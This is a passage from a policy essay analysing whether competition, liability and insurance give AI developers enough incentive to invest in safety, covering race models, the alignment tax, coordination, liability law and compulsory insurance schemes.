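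This evidence refutes the idea that Chinese institutions ignore AI safety, but it doesn't show that China and the United States are competing on alignment. The framework and the tests concern dangers that threaten China itself, and they would make sense even if America had no AI industry. Knight and Singer treat the shared dangers as a reason to cooperate. And if Chinese developers are taking some precautions, American developers lose less by taking their own.

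AI Forge's rules are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a contest. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign participants need approval. But the organisers want the results released under permissive open-source licences, ideally Apache 2.0, which would let anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, use and modify the work as soon as it is released. That is a good policy for research whose benefits grow as more developers adopt it.

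## When does a race make developers cut safety?

Competition gives AI developers a reason to skip safety work, even though customers and armed forces give them some reason to do it. A company may release a model that it knows needs another month of testing, because a competitor would otherwise release first. This pressure on each competitor to give up safety for speed because rivals might do so is called race dynamics. Critics of the incentives argument expect it to outweigh whatever buyers will pay for safety. Whether it does depends mostly on how close the competitors are, how much they would mind losing, and how much safety work slows them down.

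### Racing to the precipice

Later papers on AI races often refer back to a simple model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The race then runs like this:

1. Each team gets a score of c − s, because precautions slow it down.
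2. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
3. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. In a disaster, everyone gets 0.

The variable e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

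Teams in this model take risks because they are worse off if they lose the race. The danger doesn't come from harm to outsiders, since the winner suffers fully from any disaster it causes.

### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If it chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − d. Overtaking would therefore give the follower a payoff of at most s − d, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

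s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ d/e

So the leader chooses min(1, d/e), the smaller of 1 and d/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. Safety is total only if the leader's lead is at least as large as the enmity.

The follower loses in both cases and never cuts safety to win. It still makes the race dangerous because it could overtake a more careful leader. A company that says it must move fast because of its rivals may therefore be describing its position accurately, even if it never loses its lead.

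American politicians often talk about China as if enmity (e) were close to 1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). AE Studio's claim that an unaligned AGI would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one implies an e of exactly 1. The company meant this as a reason to invest in alignment, but in the model the same attitude makes a close race most dangerous. In David Sacks's picture, five American companies keep overtaking one another, so d is small, which in this model means less safety.

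### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate how likely a disaster is when no one yet knows how close the race will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means winning depends mostly on capability, and a small one means a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team weighs two effects of lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The two effects balance when

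s = µ/(en)

or at total safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. The table gives the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas imply when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
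| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in the paper's model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. Teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's all choose the same moderate level of risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but it then wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, a strong leader also takes big risks if another strong team is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

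There are exceptions. Full information can be safer than private information if capability matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be weak with more teams in the race.

### Adding an alignment tax

The original model assumes that one unit of safety always costs one unit of speed, which is exactly what AE Studio denies. A short extension, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on this. Multiply the cost of safety by a tax t, so that each team's score is c − ts. The follower must now choose a safety level below s − d/t to overtake, and the same reasoning as before gives the leader's choice for any positive t:

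s = min(1, d/(te))

Every team chooses total safety when the tax is zero or negative, because safety then either doesn't slow teams down or speeds them up. The table shows the leader's safety level when enmity is 1.

| Leader's lead | Tax of 1 | Tax of 0.5 | Tax of 0.1 | No tax, or a negative one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

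A small alignment tax reduces the incentive to cut safety, as a large lead does. Armstrong and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. Raising µ in their model increases every team's capability relative to what it gives up for safety, which is equivalent to lowering the tax. They thought the best available intervention might be to direct research towards approaches in which taking risks gains a team little. AE Studio's search for negative alignment taxes follows this advice.

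So the two sides can accept the same theory of races and disagree about t. Someone who thinks alignment makes models better expects t to be near or below zero, in which case racing does no harm to safety and may even improve it. Critics expect t to be well above zero for the safety work that prevents catastrophes. The evidence on the tax differs from one safety property to another, so t probably does too. Developers in a close race will do all the safety work that carries no tax, and the race will mostly affect the work that does carry one.

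The optimistic case is harder to make than the formula suggests, for two reasons. "Total safety" in the model means no chance of disaster, but a company could adopt every cheap technique known and still have an unsafe system, because some problems remain unsolved. The tax also has to include opportunity cost. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, point out that racing companies will cut safety work that adds less to their speed than other investments would, even if it adds something.

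### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

In many industries, companies are rewarded for speed without becoming reckless. Askell and colleagues use the example of drug companies, which gain a great deal by getting to market sooner but don't compete by abandoning safety. The most likely explanation, they think, is that companies in older industries have to bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers together raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

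Markets can partly deter developers from cutting safety, without help from the law, if buyers can judge how safe a product is. A company that expects to sell to the same customers for decades also has a reputation to protect. But these incentives work only if the company knows how safe its own product is and the people it harms can stop buying from it or sue it.

Askell and colleagues thought all of these conditions were weaker in AI, where even developers can overrate the safety of their own models. They also worried about sudden jumps in capability. A company that expects one breakthrough to put it years ahead of its rivals has little reason to care about next quarter's sales, and customers cannot punish it in time to prevent a catastrophe.

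They did not regard regulation as an easy solution, because regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, companies can move to another country, and badly designed rules can increase the danger. Still, the drug industry is an awkward example for opponents of mandates. It is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, so it shows that competition is compatible with safety without showing that competition produces it.

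The incentive to be first may also be weaker than people assume. The first company into a market gains customers who find it hard to switch, and it can secure scarce chips and researchers. But later entrants can copy its research, learn from its mistakes, and wait until the rules are clear. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that the advantages of entering later are often larger. They describe their paper as analyzing pessimistic scenarios in which going first gives at least a moderate advantage.

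AI development may also never reach a finish line. If companies keep trying to stay ahead of one another year after year, a company can survive losing one round and catch up after a delay. The pressure remains, though, because a narrow lead is worth defending in every round.

### When competitors can respond to each other

In a long race, companies can watch their rivals and react, which the one-shot model leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances in the background at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

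In this model, pacing means keeping capabilities level with safety research. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and 5% if they pace. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both firms are better off pacing together when that risk is more than 5% a year. At a lower risk, they gain more from the extra growth than they expect to lose from a disaster. The firms count only their own profits, so the public might want them to pace even when the risk is much lower.

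Even when pacing would suit both firms, each has to trust the other to do it. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk both firms race, and at high risk racing stops being an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, because each firm does what it expects its rival to do. A firm that expects restraint holds back because breaking away would set off a race that hurts both.

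This helps the tech right's case, because it means selfish companies could slow down without a law. But they would have to believe the danger was high. An executive who agrees with Marc Andreessen that fears of catastrophe are misplaced has no reason to slow down. The model also supports the funding claim. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by advancing only as fast as safety does. Public money for alignment could therefore ease a race even if the alignment tax is positive. In the model, though, no rate of safety progress rules out both firms racing.

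Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder. A firm that can develop a model in secret for months before releasing it can build a large lead before its rival notices, which makes breaking away more tempting. In the 2013 model, however, more information increases the danger, because teams choose once and cannot respond to what they see. AI companies can respond, so openness about their progress probably helps, especially since their public releases already show that the race is close.

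*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries, arguing that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a country gains less of an advantage from racing while its rival pauses when the technology's outcome is more uncertain. A government that can't tell whether it would win by racing has less reason to accept the danger.

### How much could coordination help?

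In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordinating. In the model, three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any company would destroy what all of them stand to gain.

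Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited their research to the level that was best for them jointly, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. The slower pace lowers the risk by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each dangerous step.

These figures depend on judgements about the future that nobody can check. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and also considers a 25% chance. The main conclusion, that competition for the prize drives most of the racing, calls for particular caution because of how Gan estimated the strength of that competition. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the competition to whatever would make them choose that amount. Ordinary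 impatience and indifference to rivals' losses explained only a small part of the racing, so competition had to explain the rest.

The model's comparison between policies is more useful than its exact probabilities. When one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than requiring every company to slow to that pace. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety while they continue to race lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, because safety researchers can still have too little time to use that computing power.

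Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limits on speed. The audits could improve safety work, but each company would still gain as much from hurrying as before.

If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by racing, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the coordinated pace without an official having to set a speed limit. But real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

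### What evidence is there from real races?

There is far more theory on this question than measurement. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) note in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that direct empirical evidence "remains limited". To gather some, they had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

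Players often chose the unsafe option, even when the highest possible chance of a setback was 90%. The researchers had predicted that these players would take fewer risks than those with a 60% maximum, but found no significant difference. A separate measure of how much each player liked risk also did not predict their choices.

The opponent's behavior mattered more. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to make unsafe choices more often, though this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. This experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness, but an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so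 the results don't show how executives would behave when a mistake could harm everyone.

The *International AI Safety Report*, prepared with help from more than 100 experts, is similarly cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk "may" be at a disadvantage, for example by losing customers while they delay a release for more testing. They don't estimate how often this happens. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these measures work in the long term. Countries may face the same trade-off, especially if they believe others are not taking comparable precautions.

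Experts disagree about whether competition will make developers cut safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered questionnaires and could revise their answers after reading one another's comments. One expert expected competition to make companies release models even when they knew that outsized harm was probable. Another thought developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident, because of the public and regulatory backlash. Fear of backlash is a real incentive, and it is strongest for accidents that people can trace to a particular company.

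The most direct testimony comes from the companies' own staff. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The number later reached about 1,337. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 467* that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

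The signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately control the pace of AI progress. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* stresses that they were asking to prepare for coordination, not to slow down immediately. Sam Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

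These people are well placed to know what pressure they face, and they weren't all speaking for one company. Anthropic had already dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally that February. But an executive may find it convenient to blame rivals for a pace the company would have chosen anyway, and some critics warn that government intervention could protect the incumbents' profits. The statement is also about speed and includes no claim that any company has skipped a particular test, although a faster schedule leaves less time for testing.

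Companies trapped in a race they dislike might agree to slow down together, but competition law may discourage them because an agreement between rivals to pause development could look like a conspiracy to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from sharing safety information or testing each other's models. He recommends new guidance and legal safe harbours for such work. Opponents of mandates can easily accept this remedy because it removes a legal obstacle to voluntary cooperation, but any company could still refuse to cooperate.

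### Can America afford safety rules?

People who oppose safety rules because of competition with China often treat every rule as a threat to America's lead. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in Lawfare, said America should outrace China in innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Whether such rules would make America lose the race depends on how much they slow its companies and how far ahead those companies are.

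Scott Alexander tries to estimate both in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in late 2025. He puts America's computing power at about ten times China's, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. The safety laws then under discussion mainly required the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic capabilities and report the results. Alexander guesses that the tests might cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a future model. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff time and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

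If costs rose by 2%, America could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. By Alexander's conversion from computing power to time, that would shorten America's lead by three to six days. Even a 10% increase would leave America with about nine times as much computing power as China.

Alexander compares this with export controls on advanced chips. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped. The ratio would be ten with smuggling at its usual rate, and about two if America openly sold China its advanced chips. Alexander notes that Sacks opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the controls. Anyone whose main concern is the lead over China should care far more about chip controls than about safety regulation.

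Rules could even help America compete. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander also thinks that a modest law now could prevent a much harsher one after an accident.

A reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of these points but disputes the 1% to 2% estimate. It compares safety rules with Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but slows far more than 2.5% of its work. Compliance can slow every decision, put off talented recruits and grow with each new rule. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly and China is close behind, losing a few months could be decisive.

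Delay does matter more than money. A rule that held up American development for a month would use up 4% to 8% of a lead of one to two years, many times more than the few days Alexander's estimate implies. But this objection applies much more strongly to rules that require permission before release than to rules about publishing a safety policy. The critic also regards much AI safety work as ordinary engineering that companies have to do anyway, and opposes vague rules more than safety rules as such. Alexander's estimates are convincing for the laws he discusses, but they wouldn't justify a long compulsory pause that China didn't share. They are also a year old, and the field changes quickly.

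America's lead over China also doesn't relieve the pressure that American companies put on one another. A rule can reduce that pressure in a way that voluntary restraint can't, because it applies to both the leader and the follower. In the two-team example, with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 1 and the original cost of safety, the leader's safety level is 0.2 without a rule. If a law, which is not part of the original model, forbade either team to go below 0.5, the follower could no longer try to overtake the leader by abandoning all its precautions. The leader could then choose 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%. This assumes that officials can measure safety and that no foreign rival is close enough to overtake both teams.

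The argument that competition will provide enough safety without mandates therefore depends mainly on how close China is to America. If America is far ahead, it can adopt modest rules without losing its lead. If China is close, American developers face pressure from abroad as well as from one another, and they are unlikely to do costly safety work voluntarily. An opponent of mandates can still reply that losing to China would be worse than the extra danger, but they would then be accepting less safety in order to win and giving up the claim that competition will provide enough of it.

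## Who bears the cost of a catastrophe?

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that causes a disaster suffers as much as anyone else, but a real company would pay for only part of the damage. Dean Ball comes closer than anyone else on the tech right to saying that markets will supply enough alignment, yet he conceded in the spring of 2026 that "market actors do not have great incentives to protect against catastrophic risks" (quoted in Baker 2026, *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*).

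Ball gives the example of a cyberattack in which someone uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage. He puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so victims who won even a fifth of the damage in court would bankrupt it. Because the company can't lose more than it is worth, Ball thought it had little reason to prevent such an event "if doing so entails real costs in the present day".

At about the same time, on 4 May, Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, called in The New York Times for tighter chip export controls and mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026). Four days later, in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed the Trump administration's reported plans to vet such models before release, and how Anthropic's Mythos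 model had changed the administration's view of the risks.

With this remark, Ball gives up the claim that market incentives are sufficient in the case of catastrophes, but he can keep much of his earlier position. He can still hold that customers will reward a model whose judgment they trust. Because he refers only to safety work with real costs, his concession doesn't cover work that pays for itself. His example is a case of misuse, in which the model may be doing exactly what its user wants, so the kind of alignment that customers pay for wouldn't have prevented the attack. Weak market incentives also don't imply that a regulator would do better.

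### How far does the incentive fall short?

Ryan Baker, who writes the newsletter norabble, accepts Ball's reasoning but thinks "little incentive" is too vague. Suppose the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The expected loss to society is

$5 trillion × 1/10,000 = $500 million

so society should be willing to spend up to $500 million to remove the risk. Baker assumes that an $800 billion company would go bankrupt once it owed about $400 billion, because much of its market value is goodwill that would vanish in a crisis. Every claim above that has the same effect on the company, which therefore counts only

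$400 billion × 1/10,000 = $40 million

The other $460 million is an externality. The company still has a substantial reason to be careful, but it is 12.5 times too small.

The company won't necessarily spend 12.5 times too little, because safety spending has diminishing returns. Baker gives the example of a company whose first $40 million cuts the risk of disaster from 100 in a million to 10 in a million, and whose next $40 million cuts it from 10 to 1. Each step cuts the risk tenfold, but the first removes 90 chances in a million and the second only 9.

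For a fuller calculation, Baker uses a curve on which the risk keeps falling by the same proportion for each dollar. The published results match a rule that every $20 million makes the disaster ten times less likely. If x is spending in millions of dollars, the company wants to minimise

x + 40 × 10^(−x/20)

which is its spending plus the expected loss that it would bear itself. Society would replace the 40 with 500. The table shows both choices, along with a case in which every dollar beyond what the company would spend voluntarily does only half as much good. Baker includes a case like this because spending that a regulator compels may be less efficient. The spending figures in the first two columns are Baker's, and most of the rest follow from the rule.

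| | Company's own choice | Best for society | Best for society if compelled spending is half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $13.3 million | $35.2 million | $45 million |
| Remaining chance of disaster | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 576,000 | 1 in 288,000 |
| Remaining expected harm | $109 million | $8.7 million | $17 million |

The company spends a little over a third of what it should, a much larger fraction than one part in 12.5, but the remaining risk is still 12.5 times too high. Spending the missing $22 million would have prevented about $100 million of expected harm. Even wasteful regulation passes the test here, since another $32 million of half-effective spending would prevent about $92 million of expected harm.

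The result depends heavily on how much safety costs. If it took $200 million to make the disaster ten times less likely, the company would spend nothing under the same rule, because its first dollar would save it less than 50 cents. The best amount for society would still be about $152 million. A company may therefore take many cheap precautions but skip expensive ones that are clearly worthwhile for society. Baker's probabilities are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real cost curve for, say, preventing a model from deceiving its developer.

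### What a bankrupt company leaves unpaid

The cap on what a company's owners can lose comes mainly from limited liability. When a company fails, its shareholders lose their shares, but victims usually can't pursue them for damages the company can't pay. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages they owe "judgment-proof". Such a person has too little reason to prevent the harm, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that this leads to both too little deterrence beforehand and too little compensation afterwards.

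For scale, Friedman cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Baker's company could pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, so the threat of a lawsuit could in principle give it the full incentive to prevent one. It could pay only 2.5% of the cost of a pandemic. The judgment-proof problem therefore begins at a very high level of damage for the richest developers, and at a much lower level for a start-up with a capable model and little money.

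A company may not even expect to lose everything it has, because the government might bail it out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this "charity hazard". A developer whose models run hospitals and military systems might reasonably expect a bailout.

Some of the harm would never lead to a lawsuit. In remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh observes that extinction would destroy all future human welfare. Future generations can't sue or buy a safer product, and any country that reduces the risk shares the benefit with every other country. For these reasons, and because competition rewards capability more than safety, Leigh expects existing institutions to invest too little in prevention. His argument supports public spending on safety, but it also applies to governments, which may also spend too little.

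### Can lawsuits do the job?

People who distrust regulators often prefer tort law, which lets victims sue those who harm them. It needs no new agency, and each company can decide how to avoid paying damages. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) notes that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. These harms are terrible, but a large company can afford the damages.

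Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a qualified defence of negligence, which makes a company pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The main alternative is strict liability, which makes it pay however careful it was. Negligence has an advantage when a company's product also benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose releasing a model would bring society $100 million of benefits, of which the company keeps $10 million, and cause $20 million of expected harm. Under strict liability the company would cancel the release, even though society would gain a net $80 million. Under negligence it could go ahead if it took reasonable care. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball has argued that AI companies will capture only a small fraction of the value they create. If he is right, making them pay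 for all the harm they cause could deter some useful work.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence cases easier to win. If a model did something much like an intentional wrong or a crime, or was plainly less safe than people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help victims who have no way to find out what went wrong inside a neural network.

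Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse", because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Suppose an engineer proposes testing whether a new model can help design a pathogen. If the test finds a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the report will be the best evidence against the company in court, and that evidence wouldn't exist if nobody had run the test. Society relies on developers to discover such dangers, since outsiders know much less about the models, so a rule that rewards ignorance could do serious damage. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers look for risks and reduce them before anything goes wrong.

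The main objection to that remedy, which Friedman raises, is that regulators know less than the companies and move more slowly, so a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. A requirement to audit every model above a certain size, for example, would miss smaller models that later became just as dangerous. The objection is stronger against detailed technical rules than against a general duty to investigate and report, which doesn't depend on predicting how the technology will develop.

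Another way to strengthen tort law is to punish companies before they cause a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan cites, has proposed strict liability for advanced AI, with punitive damages that could account for losses too large for a company to pay. If an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion, a court could add $4.6 billion for the part of the possible loss that Baker's company could never have paid. The company would still be solvent, so it could pay the penalty. But this works only if a smaller accident comes first, and the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen.

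AI companies seem to take liability seriously. In early 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that experts told Fortune (2026) was very weak on corporate liability for catastrophes. OpenAI would have had little reason to want the bill if it expected never to pay damages. It withdrew its support on 12 May and endorsed compulsory outside audits instead, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that complying with federal safety rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

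### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a leading AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other leading companies would have to cover the rest. American states use a similar arrangement for insurers, which contribute to a fund that pays a failed competitor's policyholders. Each AI company's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials would estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

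If AI developers could be made to pay for one another's disasters, victims would get more money and companies would have a reason to watch one another. Each developer would gain from making its rivals safer, so it would have more reason to share alignment techniques instead of keeping them secret. Friedman expects companies to negotiate common safety practices and outside audits, and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow this. They might also set up a jointly owned insurer that charges careful members less, as many large American law firms have done.

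The obvious objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company pay until it has nothing left before its rivals pay anything. Its incentive to avoid a catastrophe then stays as strong as it is today. But bankrupting a company could be unwise if it was about to make an important safety breakthrough or if a less scrupulous buyer would acquire its technology. For such cases, Friedman considers having rivals contribute before the company runs out of money, in the form of loans it must repay. Friedman also points out that the moral hazard already exists, with the public bearing the cost.

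A larger problem is that the extra incentive falls on the wrong companies. Suppose there are five developers like Baker's, each able to pay $400 billion. Together they could cover $2 trillion of the $5 trillion, so the industry would face an expected loss of $200 million instead of $40 million. But the developer creating the risk would still face only $40 million of that. The other $160 million would fall on its four rivals, who would have to discover what that developer was doing and persuade it to stop. Companies guard their unreleased models closely, and the scheme gives none of them a right to inspect another's.

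The formula for dividing the bill has a similar weakness. It relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect a developer's size more than its caution. A company that doubled its safety research would owe as much as before, unless officials found a way to measure the improvement. Friedman also acknowledges that the scheme depends on effective liability law, because rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first company liable.

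### What could insurers do?

Insurance can make a company pay now for the risk of a future disaster. If Baker's company had to insure against the full $5 trillion, and the 1 in 10,000 chance applied to each year, a fair premium would be $500 million a year. Making the disaster ten times less likely would cut the premium by $450 million, so the company would share society's financial incentive to reduce the risk while it was still solvent.

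It would not buy this policy voluntarily, since the policy would mostly cover damages that bankruptcy would spare it from paying. Insurance also creates moral hazard of its own. Trout's article asks when insurers reduce harm by more than that moral hazard increases it. They have several ways to do so:

- charging riskier customers more, and leaving them to pay the first part of any loss
- inspecting customers and refusing cover to those who don't follow safety practices
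- paying for safety research, or lobbying for stricter regulation of the activity they insure.

Trout finds insurance most promising where customers had poor incentives to begin with. Insurers do less to prevent ordinary product failures, because buyers already punish those, and more to prevent catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Whether an insurer reduces risk depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

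An insurer can also capture benefits that its customers ignore. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbouring houses. Its owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, but a company insuring the whole street does. Similarly, a single insurer of every leading AI developer would gain from safety research that made all of them less likely to cause a disaster.

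Trout proposes a law that would require a few major developers to carry cover for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. It would encourage them to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. It would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because no outsider would then check the company's work. Trout thinks the scheme would work best with rules that make one designated party pay regardless of fault, and that a broad requirement for shallow cover would be worse. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but states that the company did not fund the research.

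The main objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but no AI system has yet caused a $5 trillion loss. Insurers are retreating even from more ordinary AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. A price set too low could give a dangerous company a cheap policy and an apparent endorsement.

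Insurance capacity is also a problem. Compulsory cover of $50 billion would pay many victims, but Baker's company could already pay that much, so the policy would do nothing about the judgment-proof problem. Any benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and research. AI Frontiers suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers such bonds for attacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, along with a developers' mutual, special liability rules and government backstops. No bond would pay out after human extinction, and a backstop would make larger policies possible but return part of the cost to taxpayers.

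Shared liability and compulsory insurance both let companies decide how to become safer, which should appeal to people who distrust detailed regulation. But both need a statute to make companies pay costs they would otherwise avoid, so someone who wants private law to replace safety mandates would still have to accept a financial mandate.

### Wouldn't the founders suffer too?

A disaster that killed millions could also kill the developer's founders and staff, and their families. On this view, the founders and staff already have the strongest possible reason to be careful, regardless of the company's finances.

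AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) replies that a person's expected loss from taking a risk can be small compared with their gain. Suppose a founder owns 1% of an $800 billion company, and an early release would raise the company's value by 1%. The founder gains $80 million. If the release also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, fear of death will stop the founder only if they value their survival at more than $800 billion. Yet with about eight billion people alive, the release would cause 800,000 deaths on average.

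Self-preservation is a stronger deterrent when the danger is high. At a 10% risk of extinction, the founder would hold back the release if they valued their life at more than $800 million, which a billionaire easily might. But society would want to stop it at a far lower risk.

Founders may also think that the danger doesn't depend much on them. If rivals will create a 10% risk anyway, and one more company would raise it to 10.5%, a founder who stays out lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. Friedman quotes Elon Musk saying that he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". By Friedman's account, Dario Amodei has put the chance of an AI catastrophe, which would endanger him too, at between 10% and 25%, and he still runs a company building the technology. He may believe that his company makes the outcome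 safer.

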